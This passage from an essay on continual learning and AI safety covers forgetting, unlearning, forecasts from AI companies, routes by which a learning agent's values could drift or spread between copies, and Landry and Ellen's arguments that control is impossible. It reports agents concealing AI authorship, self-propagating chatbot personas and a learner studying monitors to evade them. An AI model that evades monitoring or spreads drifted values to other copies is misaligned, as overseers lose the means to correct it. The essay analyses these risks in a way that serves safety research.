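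The developer could protect the concepts as well, but each addition to the core leaves the model less able to learn. A rigid core would also be hard to correct if the developer got it wrong, and Chan's open questions include how flexible a model's values should be. Her proposal is mainly about alignment, so a model with perfectly stable values could still retain Mrs Hale's data, and an examiner would still need to know which version had acted.

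### Whether old and new lessons must interfere

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field has worried too much about catastrophic forgetting. Several studies have found that a network that seems to have forgotten a task still holds much of the relevant information in its earlier layers, so retraining only the last layers restores the ability. The essay concludes that interference between tasks "may not be fundamental".

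It also argues that scale helps. Let g be the gradient for a new task and h the gradient for an old one. A small training step on the new task changes the old task's error by about

−η (g · h)

which is zero if the two gradients are at right angles. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks tend to be closer to right angles, so new lessons disturb old ones less. The essay adds that developers already train language models in several stages on very different kinds of data. If each stage wiped out the one before, the models would not work.

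That last argument is good evidence that general knowledge can survive later training, but weaker evidence that alignment can, because alignment training usually comes near the end and little training follows it before release. If forgotten knowledge stays in the early layers, operators can more easily recover an old skill, but they will also find it harder to delete something they have promised to remove.

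Researchers also disagree about how much of a network's earlier learning survives when it learns something new. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on a seminar of 23 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2025. One participant, Gido van de Ven, argued that forgetting inside a network looks small in absolute terms but, relative to how much the network had learned from the task, tends to be just as catastrophic as the forgetting in its answers. Another, Joost van de Weijer, reported forgetting in image generators even after very small updates.

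Transfer is the bigger remaining problem, according to the essay. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models still do this poorly. Better transfer would make continual learning more useful, but a model would presumably apply bad lessons more widely too.

### Forecasts from AI companies

Some developers expect rapid progress. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that the field would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google may be interested too. Knoche reports that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said Google could build Titans into future Gemini models. Titans is a design with a memory module that updates its own weights during use.

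The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, however, thought developers could skip the problem, because larger systems with better workarounds would eventually appear to learn the way people do.

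All these statements are about what models will be able to do. A system that learned a new job in a week would probably satisfy Douglas even if nobody could delete anything from it or say which version had made a mistake. The forecasts are also hard to check. Amodei didn't describe his evidence in the remark that Transformer quotes, and people could disagree about whether Cursor's five-hour updates already count as "satisfying". Anthropic's staff may well know more about the state of the research than outsiders do, but they also have a commercial reason to sound confident.

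*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that developers could use continual learning to correct bad behaviour soon after it appears, but says it's unclear whether methods that work for abilities will also work for alignment. Chan's optimism depends on their working for alignment too, and the coding assistant that learned to refuse less is a reason to doubt that they will.

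### Three ways for values to change

According to the LessWrong post, the answer depends heavily on whether updates are bounded and readable. The post describes three ways a learning agent's values might change.

Developers may lose control of how the agent generalises. During ordinary training, they choose the tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever work it gets. The post compares this with how jobs can change people, who may become less honest about their time if their firm rewards billable hours, or more manipulative if they work in sales. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. This route has the most evidence, since researchers have repeatedly produced unwanted changes by training models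 on narrow tasks.

Agents may also change their values by thinking about them. The post uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for coming to see one's old values as examples of a simpler, broader one. A person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian this way, by deciding that honesty and kindness matter only because they increase welfare. Suppose the accountants' assistant has to be helpful to clients and honest with the tax office, and a client asks it to leave out a payment. The assistant then has to rank the two values. A frozen model without memory would lose its reasoning when the conversation ended, but a continual learner could save the ranking and use it again. After a hundred such cases, it might replace both values with one principle that fits all of them but gives a terrible answer in the next case.

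Whether agents will question their main goals is uncertain, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it. An agent could think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing. The post argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worthwhile, and that agents could come to ask the same about their main goals. Some developers encourage this kind of reflection. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models express the hope that Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them. The post supports this possibility more with philosophy than with experiments. It also points out that some changes in goals would be improvements, as when people extend their moral concern to animals.

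Finally, values may spread from one copy of an agent to another. The post describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to post text online that would recreate the personas elsewhere. Copies that share one memory don't need users' help to spread values. The post also repeats Alex Mallen's argument that this spread favours dangerous values. He argues that a copy with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, while a copy whose only goal is to finish a tax return does not. Values may spread more easily through text memory than through weights, because an agent can copy a few files much more easily than it can steal a large model.

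The three could combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a principle by reflecting on it, and save the principle where other copies will read it. If the notes are readable, a monitor might catch this at the second or third stage.

### Losing the last word

The post argues that losing the last-mover advantage also makes it less effective to filter dangerous material out of the training data. It cites O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering was the best available defence against people who retrain a model to misbehave. But a continual learner could read the missing material after release and, unlike a frozen model, retain it. It could also read about the latest monitoring systems and learn how to avoid them. If it stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what it has retained as well as what it has read.

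Knoche similarly thinks it's already hard to guarantee that a fixed model behaves safely on every input, and that this becomes a different kind of task when the model can change itself. He expects developers to rely more on monitoring during use and on limiting what a model may modify. Seth Herd, who has written about how memory affects alignment, commented on Knoche's post that he had become somewhat more optimistic about aligning such models but was still not very optimistic. He added that nobody knows how much continual learning it would take to break today's safety assumptions.

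The LessWrong post expresses hope that companies won't publicly release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates, and calls such a release "somewhat unlikely". If agents with readable notes can do most office work, companies will have little reason to take the risk. They could keep the unbounded learner in-house and release fixed snapshots of it after thorough testing.

The post says this may not hold. It predicts that once continual learning is common, somebody will publish an unbounded learner that anyone can download. If that system is much better, companies may feel they have to follow. Some work may also require changes to the weights, and the post quotes Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a system could invent whole new fields of knowledge using only notes. A learner kept inside a company could still do harm there, so the post leaves open whether the main danger lies inside or outside.

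Cursor's practice is close to the arrangement hoped for in the post, except that its five-hour cycle leaves too little time for thorough safety tests.

### The case that no design stays safe

A few writers believe the problem has no solution. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who collected impossibility results with Brcic, argues partly from the burden of proof. *The Control Problem* (2023), an essay by Remmelt Ellen, program coordinator of AI Safety Camp, quotes him as writing in 2021 that nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that people could control a generally intelligent AI. Yampolskiy says computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it.

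The check he recommends would be worthwhile, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't favour either side. Nobody has proved that it is impossible either, except under definitions that require success in every case, and engineers often succeed without first proving that they can. Ellen notes that flying machines once seemed impossible, though he thinks safe AI could equally turn out to be impossible, like perpetual motion.

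Ellen presents a more specific argument, which he credits to the philosopher Forrest Landry. It concerns machinery that learns, runs itself and makes its own replacement parts without any help from people. To stay safe, such a system would have to detect its effects on the world, model them, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its values and correct any difference. Ellen argues that each step has limits and that the errors accumulate. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) sets out the argument in nine steps, which we can shorten to five:

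1. No system can foresee or control all the effects of its actions.
2. Machinery that repairs and changes itself will therefore sometimes produce parts that promote their own survival and growth more than anyone intended.
3. Natural selection makes such parts more common.
4. Preventing this takes more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that kill living things, and they will win the competition.

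The conclusion is that the machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever values they started with. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen illustrates the fifth step with the making of computer chips, which involves melting silicon at more than 1,400°C. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of another work by Landry, calls long-term alignment from outside "strictly impossible".

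Most of the published debate is about step 4. One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected that small errors are nearly inevitable but don't have to build up, since engineers use backups and safety margins to cancel them. For instance, if each of three copies of a record has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. A defender of the argument replied by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes. Small oversights had combined in a way nobody was checking for.

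The Boeing case shows that control sometimes fails, which the objector had already accepted, but not that failures must keep growing. Ellen's better reply is that errors in a changing system may not be independent. If a safety check removes every fault it can detect, only the faults it can't detect can survive and spread. This is a reason to keep changing the tests, as it is with a supplier that reuses the same safety prompts, but it doesn't prove that every set of tests must fail.

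A reader also suspected that the argument works only if we wait forever. Its defenders deny this, and Ellen says the relevant period is decades to centuries. But if the yearly risk of catastrophe stayed at one in 100,000, catastrophe would be certain in the very long run, while the chance of it within 500 years would be only about 0.5 per cent. The argument therefore needs an estimate of how fast the risk grows. Ellen gives reasons to expect fast growth, such as how quickly factories can copy hardware, but no calculation that leads to 500 years.

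Ellen says he left the formal reasoning out of his essay to keep it brief. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked for a link to the proof of step 4, a defender answered that people first had to spend time understanding the argument's overall structure. The answer may be sincere, since new mathematics can take years to absorb. But the claim of strict impossibility is a conjecture until other people can check a proof. The worry about natural selection is still plausible, which is all that *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* claims.

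Even a valid proof would have little bearing on the accountants' assistant, which depends on people for its electricity, hardware and updates. Its supplier can also switch it off or restore an old checkpoint. Landry's argument covers new code and new hardware as well as changing weights, so if he's right, freezing the weights wouldn't protect us from self-sufficient machinery. We still don't know how to remove information about Mrs Hale from a neural network, even if he's wrong.

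### What continual learning researchers plan to study

Kanan and colleagues list four priorities set by researchers at Dagstuhl: combining learning from context with learning in the weights, finding more efficient ways to measure forgetting, studying when larger models still need special methods, and building more realistic benchmarks. They don't record any forecast or vote on whether the safety problems can be solved.

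The list includes unlearning for privacy or safety as a subject for benchmarks. One participant, Bartlomiej Twardowski, reported that removing a single concept can affect others that seem unrelated. The organisers also present continual learning as a way to bring models closer to human values. None of the four priorities is about keeping a model's refusals intact or certifying a model that changes.

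The work on measuring forgetting could help with both. The participants said that evaluating a model after an update can easily cost more than the update, and that existing tests cover only a small part of what a large model can do. They suggested looking for signs of damage in the weights or internal activations, then testing only the knowledge that seems at risk. This resembles the auditing methods described earlier.

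Some of the field's aims could conflict with safety. Christopher Kanan, one of the organisers, argued that researchers should aim to maximise how much competence a model keeps, and how much its earlier learning helps with new tasks, for each unit of computing, rather than to minimise forgetting. That aim makes sense for ordinary skills, but a refusal that matters once in a million conversations adds almost nothing to average competence, so a developer who followed his advice would need a separate rule to protect it.

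The first priority matters most for the choice between notes and weights. The participants think a promising system would learn quickly from its context and periodically train those lessons into its weights, because an ever-growing context is expensive. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* considers a similar combination, in which a model writes and retrieves notes and later trains on them. Once such a system has trained on its note about Mrs Hale, deleting the note no longer removes the lesson. The supplier could keep personal notes out of that training, but it would first have to separate them from the general lessons, and a note such as "be discreet with married clients" is partly personal and partly general.
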